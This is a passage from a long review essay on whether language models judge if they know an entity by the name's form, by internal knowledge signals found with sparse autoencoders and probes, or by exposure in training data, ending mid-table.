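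Forty other students then tried to answer the questions and estimated their chance of choosing the right answer from four options. Their average estimate was 49% for questions with a familiar name and 33% for the rest. The larger categories also raised the average estimate, from 38% to 45%, but mainly when the name was familiar. In a later experiment, this combined effect appeared only when people judged after a delay, as expected if the search takes time. Students answered only 12% of the questions and got a quarter of those answers right, so the familiar names raised confidence far beyond what people knew.

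However, people find *Swan Lake* familiar because they have come across it before. The experiment therefore shows that a familiar name can create a feeling of knowing, but not that a name can seem familiar just from how it looks.

### Why *hension* seems familiar

The clearest evidence on that point comes from memory tests with pseudowords. Whittlesea and Williams (1998), in *Why Do Strangers Feel Familiar, but Friends Don't?*, asked people to study a list of items and later say whether each test item had been on it. People falsely recognised new pseudowords that were easy to pronounce, such as *hension*, more often than new real words.

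Ease of reading alone does not seem to explain this, because real words are even easier to read. Whittlesea and Williams argued that people feel they have seen an item before when it is easier to read than they expected. People expect to read *table* smoothly, but they are surprised to read *hension* smoothly when it turns out to mean nothing, and they attribute that ease to having seen it before. *The Discrepancy-Attribution Hypothesis* (2001) reports similar effects for material other than language.

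The same pair varied the context in *The Source of Feelings of Familiarity* (2000). Items that seemed strongly familiar on their own seemed new when they followed a context that rhymed with them or was related in meaning. The context probably led people to expect the item to be easy to process, so its ease no longer needed an explanation.

These experiments measured whether people thought they had seen an item on a recent list, which is a more limited claim than knowing what the item is, but they show that a string can seem familiar to someone who has never seen it. They also complicate the form account, because the most wordlike string need not seem the most familiar. If language models behaved similarly, they might claim to know the same invented name more often after one question than after another, and researchers comparing names would have to keep the surrounding wording the same.

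### Why a model might use the same shortcut

A language model has easy access to information about how typical a name is. When it predicts the token after *Wilson*, it calculates how likely *Brown* is to follow. Calculations at later tokens can draw on this one, so the model can use the name's predictability when it begins its answer. By contrast, it can recall where a particular player was born only if it has learned something about that player.

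How typical a name looks is also informative, because most names that people ask about are real, and real names tend to look like other real names. Suppose users ask a model about 1,000 names, and it has stored facts about 900 of them.

| | Ordinary-looking names | Odd-looking names |
|---|---|---|
| Model has stored facts | 810 | 90 |
| Model has stored nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Share with stored facts | 94% | 64% |

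An odd-looking name can change a model's estimate of whether it has stored facts about an entity more than an ordinary-looking name does. For example, if the estimate is 90% before the name's appearance is considered, an ordinary-looking name might raise it only to 94%, while an odd-looking one might lower it to 64%.

If the model labels a name as known whenever the chance that it is known is above 80%, it will accept every ordinary-looking name and reject every odd-looking one. It will be right 86% of the time without recalling any facts. But if a researcher tests it only on invented names, it will be wrong about every ordinary-looking one.

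This argument shows why a model could use the form of a name, but only experiments can show whether any model does. Training could equally teach a model to rely on signals of stored facts, and those signals would separate the two rows of the table better.

### Pseudowords that sound more like words than real words do

Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, tested wordlikeness against being a real word. They trained eight small models and gave them 4,129 pairs, each with a real English word and a pseudoword. A model passed if it scored the real word higher.

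Four of the models learned from about 10 million words of text and four from about 100 million. At each size, one model received the text in ordinary spelling, and the other three received it as a continuous stream of speech sounds. Of those three, one received the sounds alone, one also received markers for the boundaries between phrases, and one received markers for both boundaries and intonation.

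The researchers measured how typical each item sounds by the probability of every sound given the two before it:

typicality = Σ log P(sound | previous two sounds)

They estimated these probabilities from a list in which each word counts once, however common it is. A score closer to zero means a more typical sequence. In 2,129 of the pairs, the two items have nearly equal scores. For example, *pencil* and the pseudoword *blaver* both score −18.7, and *foppish* and *cenfse* both score about −25.

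In the other 2,000 pairs, which are *inverted*, the pseudoword sounds more typical than the real word. For example, *gestalt* scores −39.9 while *plation* scores −13.2, and *kinetic* scores −37.5 while *noment* scores −13.3. The two items in each pair have the same number of sounds.

The models in this study fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. To score an item, the researchers hid each token in turn and added up the log-probabilities that the model gave to the hidden tokens. The table shows how often the real word scored higher; guessing would give 50%.

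| Training input | Real word is one token | Real word is several tokens | Inverted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 million words** | | | |
| Spelling | 99.1% | 76.8% | 49.9% |
| Sounds | 94.2% | 81.9% | 50.6% |
| Sounds and phrase boundaries | 94.8% | 79.9% | 48.9% |
| Sounds, boundaries and intonation | 93.0% | 80.0% | 47.9% |
| **100 million words** | | | |
| Spelling | 98.0% | 81.3% | 49.6% |
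| Sounds | 98.8% | 80.1% | 39.6% |
| Sounds and phrase boundaries | 98.2% | 80.8% | 44.4% |
| Sounds, boundaries and intonation | 97.9% | 80.7% | 42.1% |

The near-perfect results in the first column are weak evidence that the models know words. Ku and Pierrehumbert point out that almost any model gives a high probability to a real word that is a single token. The middle column is more informative because the real word there is also split into several tokens, and the model still prefers it about four times in five.

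Every model scored near or below 50% on the inverted pairs. A program that used only the three-sound measure would get all of these pairs wrong, because the researchers chose pairs on which that measure favors the pseudoword. A score between 40% and 50% therefore suggests that the models were also influenced by whether an item was a real word, and that their experience with the real word roughly cancelled out the typical sound of the pseudoword. The number of tokens may also have affected the scores, since a pseudoword like *plation* could consist of a few common pieces.

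Among the models trained on sounds, the larger ones did worse on the inverted pairs. Ku and Pierrehumbert conclude that the larger models had learned the sound patterns of their input more sharply. But these models had both more parameters and more training text, and the researchers trained each model only once, so it isn't clear which difference caused the worse performance or how much the result would vary between training runs. The comparison is less strict for the models trained on spelling, because the researchers inverted the pairs by sound and not by letters.

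They then examined an earlier test, BabySLM, which pairs real words with pseudowords from the program Wuggy. The real word had the more typical sequence of sounds in 70.3% of the 17,706 pairs when measured three sounds at a time, and in 58.1% when measured two at a time. A model that had learned only three-sound patterns would therefore score about 70% without knowing any words. Tests built on invented names could have the same flaw.

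The main limit of Ku and Pierrehumbert's evidence is that they measured the probabilities models assign to strings and did not ask the models whether they knew a word. Their largest models also have only about 92 million parameters, far fewer than the models people talk to. The results show that a high probability can reflect typical sounds as much as experience with the word, which makes name probability a poor measure of knowledge. They do not show whether a large model uses the same information when it is asked whether it knows something.

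### Evidence that models miss letter patterns

In the Italian experiments by Chen and colleagues, models mostly did not pick up the same letter patterns in pseudowords that readers do. This is evidence against the idea that models judge names the way readers judge pseudowords.

Chen and colleagues used two tasks that earlier researchers had given to Italian speakers. Each task had 60 participants and 50 items. In the first, participants saw a real word and chose which of two pseudowords was closer to it in meaning. For *alcolismo* (alcoholism), the options were *enfi* and *mavinchi*. In the second, they saw a pseudoword and chose between two real words. For *troganerio*, the options were *plotone* (platoon) and *assessore* (a local government official).

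Neither task has an official right answer, so the researchers measured how often a model made the same choice as an individual participant. They tested five language models, all now well behind the best: GPT-4o, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Minerva-7B, which was trained on Italian as one of its main languages. Each received two versions of the instructions, one of which told it to answer as a native speaker. The researchers compared these models with fastText, a much simpler program that represents a string by combining the short letter sequences it contains.

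| Task | Language models | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two pseudowords | 48.5–58.8% | 66.3% |
| Choose between two real words | 44.3–59.7% | 58.1% |

When the options were pseudowords, only Minerva-7B agreed with people reliably more often than chance, and only under one version of the instructions. Its advantage over chance was no longer reliable when the researchers used only the 35 items that every model had answered properly. When the options were real words, the other four models each beat chance under at least one version, and the best did slightly better than fastText.

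People often disagreed with one another too, typically about as much as in a 71–29 split, so no program could have matched every participant. But fastText came much closer to matching them than the language models did in the first task, which shows that the letters contained some information that people used.

The models' answers were also unstable. Each model answered every item three times and gave the same answer each time for only 16–60% of items, depending on the model and the instructions. Three coin flips all match 25% of the time, so some of the models may have been close to guessing rather than consistently following a different pattern.

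This is a serious problem for any version of the form account that assumes the findings about readers also hold for models. It is less damaging to the general idea that models judge by form, because Chen and colleagues asked the models about meaning, not whether any of the strings seemed familiar. A person can find *mavinchi* wordlike and have no idea whether it resembles *alcolismo* in meaning. A model could likewise respond to how typical a string looks and still fail to choose between two pseudowords based on meaning.

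They also acknowledge that the models may have seen too little Italian. Minerva-7B's better result in the first task fits this explanation, although the model did worse than the others in the second.

### How token splitting hides resemblance

Chen and colleagues' other explanation is that tokens conceal the relevant letters. The English words *glitter* and *glisten* show how this can happen. A program like fastText looks at overlapping sequences. With sequences of three characters, and a mark for the start and end of each word, it receives:

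- *glitter*: ‹gl, gli, lit, itt, tte, ter, er›
- *glisten*: ‹gl, gli, lis, ist, ste, ten, en›

*Glisten* and *glitter* share two of their seven sequences, and these include the *gl-* that also begins *glow* and other English words about shining. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits *glisten* into *g* and *listen* but *glitter* into *gl* and *itter*, so the two words share no tokens.

Changing one letter in a name makes little difference to a reader, but the tokenizer can then split it into completely different tokens. Two strings can also share a token even though a reader would see no useful resemblance between them.

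Chen and colleagues cite research by David Haslett in which models both overestimated and underestimated similarity. Models judged the Chinese characters for *camel* and *tailbone* to be too similar, because the tokenizer gives both the same first token. They judged the French verb *entrons* (we enter) to be unlike *portons* (we carry) and *sortons* (we go out), although all three end in *-ons*. The tokenizer had put the ending of *entrons* inside a larger piece, *rons*.

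These were judgements of similarity, not claims to know something, but they suggest that tokens influence which strings seem alike to a model. Tokens probably don't fully determine this, because training text contains spelling lists, rhymes and misspellings, from which a model can learn something about the letters inside its tokens. A larger model with more training text might learn more about those letters, so results from older models may exaggerate how much newer ones miss.

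### When familiar parts do not help

People rate words as more familiar when they contain familiar parts, but GPT-J does not assign such words higher probabilities. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found this in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, using 2,835 rare English words, 1,005 of which consist of a simpler word with added parts.

GPT-J gave the words with recognisable parts lower probabilities than the rest. It seems to differ from people here because it depends more on word frequency. Across all 19,320 words, frequency in the training text explained 75% of the variation in GPT-J's log-probabilities but only 37% of the variation in people's ratings. The words with recognisable parts were slightly rarer than the others, and their parts did not raise GPT-J's probabilities enough to offset this.

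This counts against the idea that familiar parts automatically make a string seem familiar to a model. But the researchers compared human ratings with a model's probabilities, and a model might answer differently if asked how familiar a word is. GPT-J is also far behind current models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Other evidence from the same study is more favourable to the form account. Hofmann and colleagues invented 200 adjectives and tested whether GPT-J favoured *-ity* or *-ness* when turning each into a noun. For *pepulative*, it favoured *-ness*. Most similar adjectives in the training text take *-ity*, but some of the closest ones, such as *manipulative*, take *-ness*. *Manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times, compared with 26 for *manipulativity*.

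For adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous*, where English is inconsistent, the program that best predicted GPT-J's choice of ending compares each new word with stored words and gives more weight to common ones. It matched about 70% of the choices, compared with 66% for the best program that used general rules, and the advantage was statistically reliable only for *-ous*. GPT-J therefore seems to have treated a new string partly according to the particular words it resembles. Models would need this kind of process to judge names by their form, although choosing an ending is a different task from deciding whether a word is familiar.

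### Resemblance in tokens and phrases

If language models judge names by their form, the important resemblance may be between tokens and the phrases they make up. Research on readers usually measures resemblance by shared letters or sounds, but the Italian results and the effects of token splitting suggest that this measure is wrong for language models.

*Wilsom Brown* is closer in spelling to *Wilson Brown* than *Wilson Green* is, differing by one letter rather than three. But *Wilson Green* is a common first name followed by a common surname, while a tokenizer may have to break *Wilsom* into pieces that rarely occur together. If models judge a name's form by its tokens, they should claim to know Wilson Green more often than Wilsom Brown.

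The same reasoning applies to names with a recognisable pattern. An invented treaty can be named *Treaty of* followed by what looks like a town, and an invented disease can be named with a surname followed by *syndrome*. There may be no real name spelled much like it, yet the invented name still follows a pattern that occurs thousands of times in the model's training data. A measure of spelling similarity such as Coltheart's N would miss this pattern.

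The token-based version is harder to tell apart from the exposure account, because a model can recognise a common token or phrase only if it has seen it often. The exposure account requires the name itself to be well known or frequent in the training text, while the form account requires only its parts to be. Reder and Ritter's arithmetic experiment is a better human precedent for the token-based version than lexical decision is. Their participants had practised with 25 and 39 as whole numbers, and the familiarity of those numbers was enough to make them think they knew the answer to a multiplication they had never done.

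## The case that models detect what they have stored

A language model could have an internal monitor for what is in its memory, even though experiments on the feeling of knowing cast doubt on the idea that people have one. According to the knowledge account, by the time a model has processed a name, it has computed a signal for whether it can recall facts about the entity. On this account, chat training then connects the signal to the model's replies, so that the model abstains when it can recall nothing.

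The broader claim that models can predict what they know owes much to Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, who in 2022 trained models to estimate, from a question alone, their chance of answering it correctly. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, credit them with finding that models broadly represent calibrated uncertainty about their own knowledge. A model's estimates are calibrated if, for example, it correctly answers about 70% of the questions to which it gives a 70% chance. That research concerned whole questions, while the main evidence for entity names comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who looked inside the model for a signal of whether it knows an entity.

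### Splitting an internal state into features

In Gemma 2 2B, the internal state for each token is a list of 2,304 numbers in each of 26 layers. Single numbers in this list rarely have a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate, smaller network that rewrites the list as a combination of items from a much larger set of *features*:

state ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction, a fixed list of 2,304 numbers, and each *a* is the strength of that feature at the current token. The list *b* is the same for every token. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the state accurately with as few active features as possible, so nearly all the strengths are zero. At the end of the name LeBron James, for instance, the active features might include one for basketball and one for surnames. Researchers don't choose the features in advance. They work out what each one stands for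 by checking where it is active.

They can also *steer* the model by adding a multiple of one direction to its state and watching how its output changes:

new state = state + α × d

### Finding the known and unknown directions

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database. They asked the model to complete sentences about each one's attributes, such as the director of the film *12 Angry Men*, a player's birthplace or team, or a city's population or elevation. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got none right. Both groups therefore consist of real entities, and the labels depend on what this model recalled.

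They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. To find features for unknown entities, they gave each one a separation score:

score = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active

A feature that is active on 80% of unknown films and 10% of known films scores 0.7 for films. To find features for known entities, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They wanted features that work for every type of entity, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. A feature that scores 0.9 for three types and 0.1 for the fourth ranks below one that scores 0.5 for all four. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of randomly chosen tokens.

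Separation improved up to about the ninth layer and then levelled off. Similar features appeared in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, later tested the two selected Gemma 2 2B features on 800 entities not used in the selection. The known feature had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown feature 0.745.

The form account does not easily explain some of the examples. The known feature is active on *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song *Yellow Submarine*, while the unknown feature is active on *20 Angry Men*, *Turquoise Submarine* and the name Wilson Brown. The altered titles use ordinary words in an ordinary order, so they look about as much like titles as the real ones. However, these examples were chosen, and the exposure account explains them just as well, because *20 Angry Men* must be very rare in the training text.

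Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of new songs on which the feature is active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |

New songs have real titles, so a signal that responded only to whether a string looks like a title should have treated many of them as known. But the models had neither learned facts about most of these songs nor read about them, so the result can't show whether the signal depends on knowledge or exposure. In the two Gemma models, the unknown feature also missed almost half of the songs.

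### What steering did to the answers

Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect what a chat model writes. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which normally abstained on some of them. When they added the unknown direction, at about twice the size of the model's own state, it abstained on nearly all of them, whatever the type of entity. Adding random features did not have this effect.

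The effect varied with strength in the model's replies about Leo Barnhorst, whose birthplace it had given as Berlin. At a strength of 200, the reply was that the model had no access to such information, and at 700 it was a request for the correct spelling of his name. At 1,200, the reply began with a meaningless fragment of a word.

The researchers could also steer the model into answering. It normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when they added the known direction. Across all the questions, however, adding this direction reduced abstentions only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and did not reduce them in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma abstained much less often when the researchers changed its weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown direction.

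The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, yet their directions changed the chat model's replies. Ferrando and colleagues take this to suggest that chat training used an existing mechanism. On the knowledge account, this is why chat models abstain.

These results concern abstentions and made-up answers. Only one part of the study measured whether the model claims to know an entity, using a yes/no question about whether it is sure it does. Adding the unknown direction to questions about known entities reduced the model's preference for "Yes", and adding the known direction to questions about unknown entities increased it slightly. The evidence that the signal controls whether a model declines to answer is therefore much better than the evidence that it controls what the model says it knows.

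### How the signal could affect recall

A model uses *attention* to move information from one token to another, and each layer has several *attention heads* that do this in parallel. In Gemma 2 2B, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads extract attributes from that token and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

Ferrando and colleagues located these steps with *activation patching*. They ran the model on a prompt about a known entity, copied its internal state from one place into a run on a prompt about an unknown entity, and measured how far this restored the known entity's answer. Two of the later heads were useful for all four types of entity. One promoted the team names *Clippers* and *Raptors* for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and the other promoted *German* for the town of Detmold and *reggae* for the song *Boombastic*.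 Both heads attended more to known names than to unknown names.

Adding the unknown direction reduced attention to the name even when the entity was known, and adding the known direction increased it. The researchers compared each effect with those of ten random features. The known direction raised attention significantly more than all ten random features did in both Gemma models, and significantly more than seven of the ten did in Llama. The unknown direction lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten did in Gemma 2 2B and all ten did in Llama, but significantly more than only one did in Gemma 2 9B.

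The signal may therefore help determine whether the model recalls anything, which makes the labels harder to interpret. If the unknown direction responds to rare names and then reduces the attention that recall depends on, the model would get more attributes wrong for those names, and the researchers would label them unknown. The direction would then match the labels well even though it started as a signal of rarity.

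### A default of "can't answer"

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They also split the model's states into features, then traced which features strengthen or suppress others. When a user asks a question, "can't answer" features are active by default. If the question names an entity the model recognises, known-entity features suppress them and the model answers.

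The researchers compared Michael Jordan with Michael Batkin, an invented person. When they asked the model which sport Jordan plays, his name activated the known-entity features, which suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, and it answered basketball. Nothing suppressed that default for Batkin, so the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

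The same circuit can explain some mistakes about real people. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. It apparently recognised his name strongly enough to suppress the default but did not retrieve a paper he had written.

This fits poorly with a strict version of the knowledge account, because the features seem to respond to the entity in general and not to the fact in question. A defender could reply that the model surely knows other facts about Karpathy, so it would still be accurate to say that it knows *him*. The example doesn't show what would happen with a name that the model had seen often in training without learning anything about its bearer. The circuit is also compatible with the form account, since an invented name that closely resembles real ones might partly activate the known-entity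 features and so weaken the default.

### Detecting the difference without controlling the answer

Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained to reason. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.731–0.898). A simple probe reached 0.887 (0.823–0.941), but the intervals overlap widely, so the two are statistically indistinguishable. As in Gemma, the signal was clearest in the middle layers.

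Vicentino wanted to use the signal to make the model answer when it had knowledge and abstain when it didn't. Steering with the single best feature had no effect on this. Switching off 200 features at once had a much larger effect than switching off 200 random ones, but it made the answers less accurate, which became clear only when another AI model checked them. Wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct ones had fallen from 8% to none. Vicentino denies calibration in the title because the intervention made the model invent more without making it better at judging when to answer. The experiment is also limited in what it can show about knowledge, because the model answered only 8% of the questions about "known" entities correctly even before the intervention.

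Galeone and colleagues found a similar gap in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. A probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, from 50 about real ones. But a direction that detects invented entities was almost perpendicular to one that makes the model decline to answer (the cosine of the angle between them was 0.12). When the researchers added one detection direction, built from the average difference between the two sets of questions, the model declined to answer less often.

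Che and Li suggest that the original steering worked so well because it pushed the unknown feature far beyond any strength the feature reached on ordinary questions. When they reproduced the steering, abstentions on 400 questions about unknown entities rose from 33% to 79%. On another 400 questions, they set the feature at the last token of the name to a strength near the top of its natural range. Abstentions rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), so this may have had no effect. At the strength the original steering had reached, the increase was 12 points.

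They then paired 148 questions about known entities with questions of the same type about unknown ones, and copied the unknown feature's strength from each unknown-entity question into its partner. If the feature carried all the information behind abstention, the model would then abstain as often on the known-entity questions as on the unknown-entity ones. Copying it produced only 12% of the difference in abstentions. Copying the known feature's strength produced 5%, and neither result was distinguishable from zero.

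A direction based on the average difference between known and unknown entities did better. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value from questions about unknown entities into questions about known ones reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but copying the other way removed only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. The models may therefore spread the relevant information over many features or keep copies of it in several places. Single features like those Ferrando and colleagues selected seem to carry only a small part of it.

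*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports a stronger steering result in Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka built a familiarity direction from the average difference between famous Polish athletes and a mixture of obscure and invented ones. Steering the model towards "unfamiliar" on famous athletes raised abstentions from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards "familiar" on the obscure and invented athletes lowered abstentions from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies.

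The additions that produced these changes were about 39% and 13% of the size of the model's state, much less than in the original steering of Gemma 2. However, Brzezinka added the direction at every position while the model wrote its answer, so the experiment doesn't show that this signal normally affects whether the model answers.

The same models also show that a signal alone is not enough to make a model decline to answer. Gemma-4-12B declined 52–64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% when asked about cities. The largest models of three other families never declined in 1,600 answers each, although probes separated real from invented names in all three. Whether a model declines thus depends heavily on how its developers trained it to respond.

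### Recall is not the same as truth

If the signal exists, it may register that the model is recalling something, even when what it recalls is wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) by dividing wrong answers into two kinds. Some are guesses with little connection to the name, as when a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland. Others rely on a strong association the model has learned. For example, it may say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together.

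The researchers told the two kinds of error apart by blocking attention to the name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as *associated* with the entity if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of 12,293 answers from Llama 3 8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

They then measured how well different signals distinguish correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

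| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Internal state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Probes easily detect errors that the model makes when it has little to recall (unassociated errors), but they are much worse at detecting false associations (associated errors). Training the model to abstain had the same limitation. After training on unassociated errors, the model declined to answer 82% of new questions that had led to such errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined to answer 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

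This supports the part of the knowledge account that says models register whether they are recalling something. But *retrievable knowledge* means true facts, and a false association produces much the same internal signal. Karpathy's supposed paper could well be such a false association. The difference may matter little in practice when a model claims to know an entity, because false associations were concentrated among popular entities, and models usually know something true about those too.

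The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the account. Page views contain no information about what Llama has stored, yet they separated correct answers from unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did.

### The signal could track frequency or form

Because the names of known entities also tend to be more frequent, shorter in tokens and more typical, a signal for any of these properties would separate known from unknown entities to some extent. Suppose common names make up 80% of the known entities and 20% of the unknown ones, and a signal registers only whether a name is common or rare. Its AUROC is the chance that the known entity is common and the unknown one rare, plus half the chance of a tie:

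0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

This is nearly as high as the result for Vicentino's best feature. If the comparison included only equally common names, the AUROC would fall to 0.5.

The studies differ in what they controlled.

| Study | What it compared | What it matched | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Real entities with recalled or missed attributes | Entity type | Frequency, token count, typicality |
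| Che and Li | The same kinds of entity | Question type | Frequency, token count, typicality |
| Galeone and colleagues | Real and invented entities | Question topic | Frequency, how invented the name looks |
| Brzezinka | Real and invented Polish entities | Entity type, token count | Letter sequences, frequency of name parts |

Frequency is an especially plausible alternative because models' internal states contain much information about it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical model that can predict how often a term occurred in the training text from how neatly a language model represents facts about it. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tried to reconstruct whole names from the internal state at each name's last token, where Ferrando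 and colleagues also looked for their features. They succeeded for up to 65% of names, and a name's frequency affected success more than its number of tokens did.

The invented names used by Galeone and colleagues could also be detected early. The magnitude of the vector representing the entity's token before the first layer was enough to classify 83% of the entities correctly, and no recall can have taken place at that point. The researchers answer that an attention head also separated common real entities from obscure ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993, even though the names in the two groups looked alike. This weakens the explanation that models judge by how a name looks, but not the explanation that they judge by how often it appears, since obscure entities are by definition mentioned less.

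Ferrando and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that their features only track how predictable a token is. For example, *James* is easy to predict after *LeBron*. They compared feature strength with token probability across a large sample of web text and found correlations between 0 and 0.067, which they call negligible.

These low figures are less reassuring than they look. The known feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a feature that is almost always off can't correlate strongly with anything that varies across all tokens. If the feature were simply on or off, the correlation would be

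r = D × √(0.006 × 0.994) ≈ 0.077 × D

where *D* is the difference in average probability between the tokens where it is on and those where it is off, measured in standard deviations. A correlation of 0.067 would then mean a difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The same calculation gives about 0.07 for the known feature in Llama, so predictability may be a reasonable explanation in one model and a poor one in another. A better test would have compared known and unknown names of equal probability.

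Brzezinka measured how well form alone separates real Polish names from invented ones. The study used 1,200 real entities, spread evenly from obscure to famous, and 240 invented ones with similar token counts. A classifier that used only short letter sequences reached an AUROC of 0.786, while probes of the largest model in each of four families reached 0.859–0.934 on held-out names. The internal signal therefore contains more than these letter patterns. But the patterns alone separate the names fairly well, and a classifier that also used how common each first name and surname is might do better.

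Che and Li held the entity constant and changed only its name. They gave Gemma 2 2B 500 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair using a common name, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, and the other using a rare alias, such as *BFP4F*. The common names strengthened the known feature and raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. The feature could reflect how well the model can retrieve facts through a particular name, or how often that name appeared in its training data. Copying the model's whole state from the common name to the alias restored the gain in accuracy, but copying only the strength of the known feature did not, so the feature accompanied better recall but did not cause it.

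The best evidence that the signal reflects more than fame is Brzezinka's finding that, after controlling for entity type and Wikipedia page views, familiarity scores still helped to predict which questions Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B would get wrong. The Qwen result rests on very few successes, because the model answered correctly in most attempts for only 7 of 240 real entities. Page views also measure readers' interest, which is only a rough guide to how often a name appeared in the training text, so exact counts might explain some or all of the remaining effect.

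## The case that models report how well known a name is

People often recognise a politician's name from headlines without being able to say anything about the person. On the exposure account, a language model can similarly claim to know an entity because the name appeared often in its training data, even if it can't say anything about the entity.

Researchers have often interpreted people's familiarity ratings for a word as a measure of how often those people have met it, according to *Word Familiarity and Frequency* (2018). A related measure, *prevalence*, is the percentage of people who know a word. *Features of lexical complexity* describes prevalence figures for 62,000 English words, based on data from about 221,000 native speakers.

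For names, the counterpart of prevalence is fame, which usually, but not always, goes together with a model's exposure to the name. Li and Shi give the example of tuixue.online, a website that tracked US visa appointments and had a peak audience of nearly a million. Only 39% of the models they tested recognised it, compared with 78% for nanoGPT, a programming project with a far smaller audience. They suggest that people told one another what the site did but rarely wrote its name in text that models learn from.

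### Measuring which names models recognise

Li and Shi's score, *NameRank*, is the share of 36 models that recognise an entity. They applied it to 4,685 entities in 54 groups, including olympiad medallists, researchers, athletes, chefs and software projects. They gave each model the name with a short description, such as a person's role, employer and field. They then asked what the model knew about the entity and told it to reply "unknown" if it did not recognise it.

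Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared each reply with a reference text and, following Li and Shi's rule, credited only specific facts that the replying model could not have guessed. A score of 0.5 means that 18 of the 36 models produced such a fact. Named machine-learning methods averaged 0.92, working researchers 0.40, and people listed as authors of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card 0.09. The fictional controls scored close to zero.

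The models mostly recognised the same entities. Differences between entities explained 56% of the variation in the judge's verdicts, while differences between models explained only 9%. The groups also ranked in the same order under two other judges, although one of them, GPT-5.1, credited 42% of a sample of replies and Gemini credited 57% of the same sample. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact scores.

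Fame predicts recognition well in some areas. For 258 news events, average recognition rose from 0.61 in the tenth with the fewest Wikipedia page views to 0.95 in the tenth with the most. Page views correlated with recognition at 0.83 among actors, but at only 0.05 among lesser-known researchers. Studies that use page views to control for exposure, such as Brzezinka's, may therefore do so much better for some groups than for others.

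The replies also contain many unsupported claims. The prompt offered "unknown" as an answer, so any other reply implies that the model recognises the entity. About a third of these other replies (43,831 of 128,349) contained no fact that the judge accepted. Some models never answered "unknown" and always wrote a confident biography.

### Asking a model which of two entities it knows better

NameRank measures retrievable knowledge, so Li and Shi ran a separate test of what models claim to know. They gave three of the 36 models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) pairs drawn from 400 real and 30 fictional entities, again with short descriptions. For each pair, they asked the model which entity it knew more specific, verifiable facts about. It could answer the first, the second, equal or neither.

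Asking a model to compare two entities has an advantage over asking a yes/no question, because a general tendency to say yes does not favour either entity. The order of the entities had little effect. When the researchers swapped them in 335 of the 3,350 pairs, the models gave consistent answers 85–90% of the time.

To turn these choices into a ranking, the researchers used a *Bradley–Terry scale*, a method that also ranks chess players and chatbots from the results of individual contests. It gives each entity a strength *s* and assumes that

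P(A preferred to B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Suppose three entities have strengths of 6, 3 and 1. The model should prefer the first to the second in 6/9 (67%) of comparisons, and the second to the third in 3/4 (75%). The scale also predicts that it will prefer the first to the third in 6/7 (86%), even if nobody compared those two. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the observed choices.

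Li and Shi used an extended version that allows "equal" answers, but they left out the "neither" answers. The scale therefore shows which entities a model claims to know better, but not whether it claims to know them at all.

They then used the Spearman correlation to compare each model's ranking with several other measures. This correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

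| Each model's ranking compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
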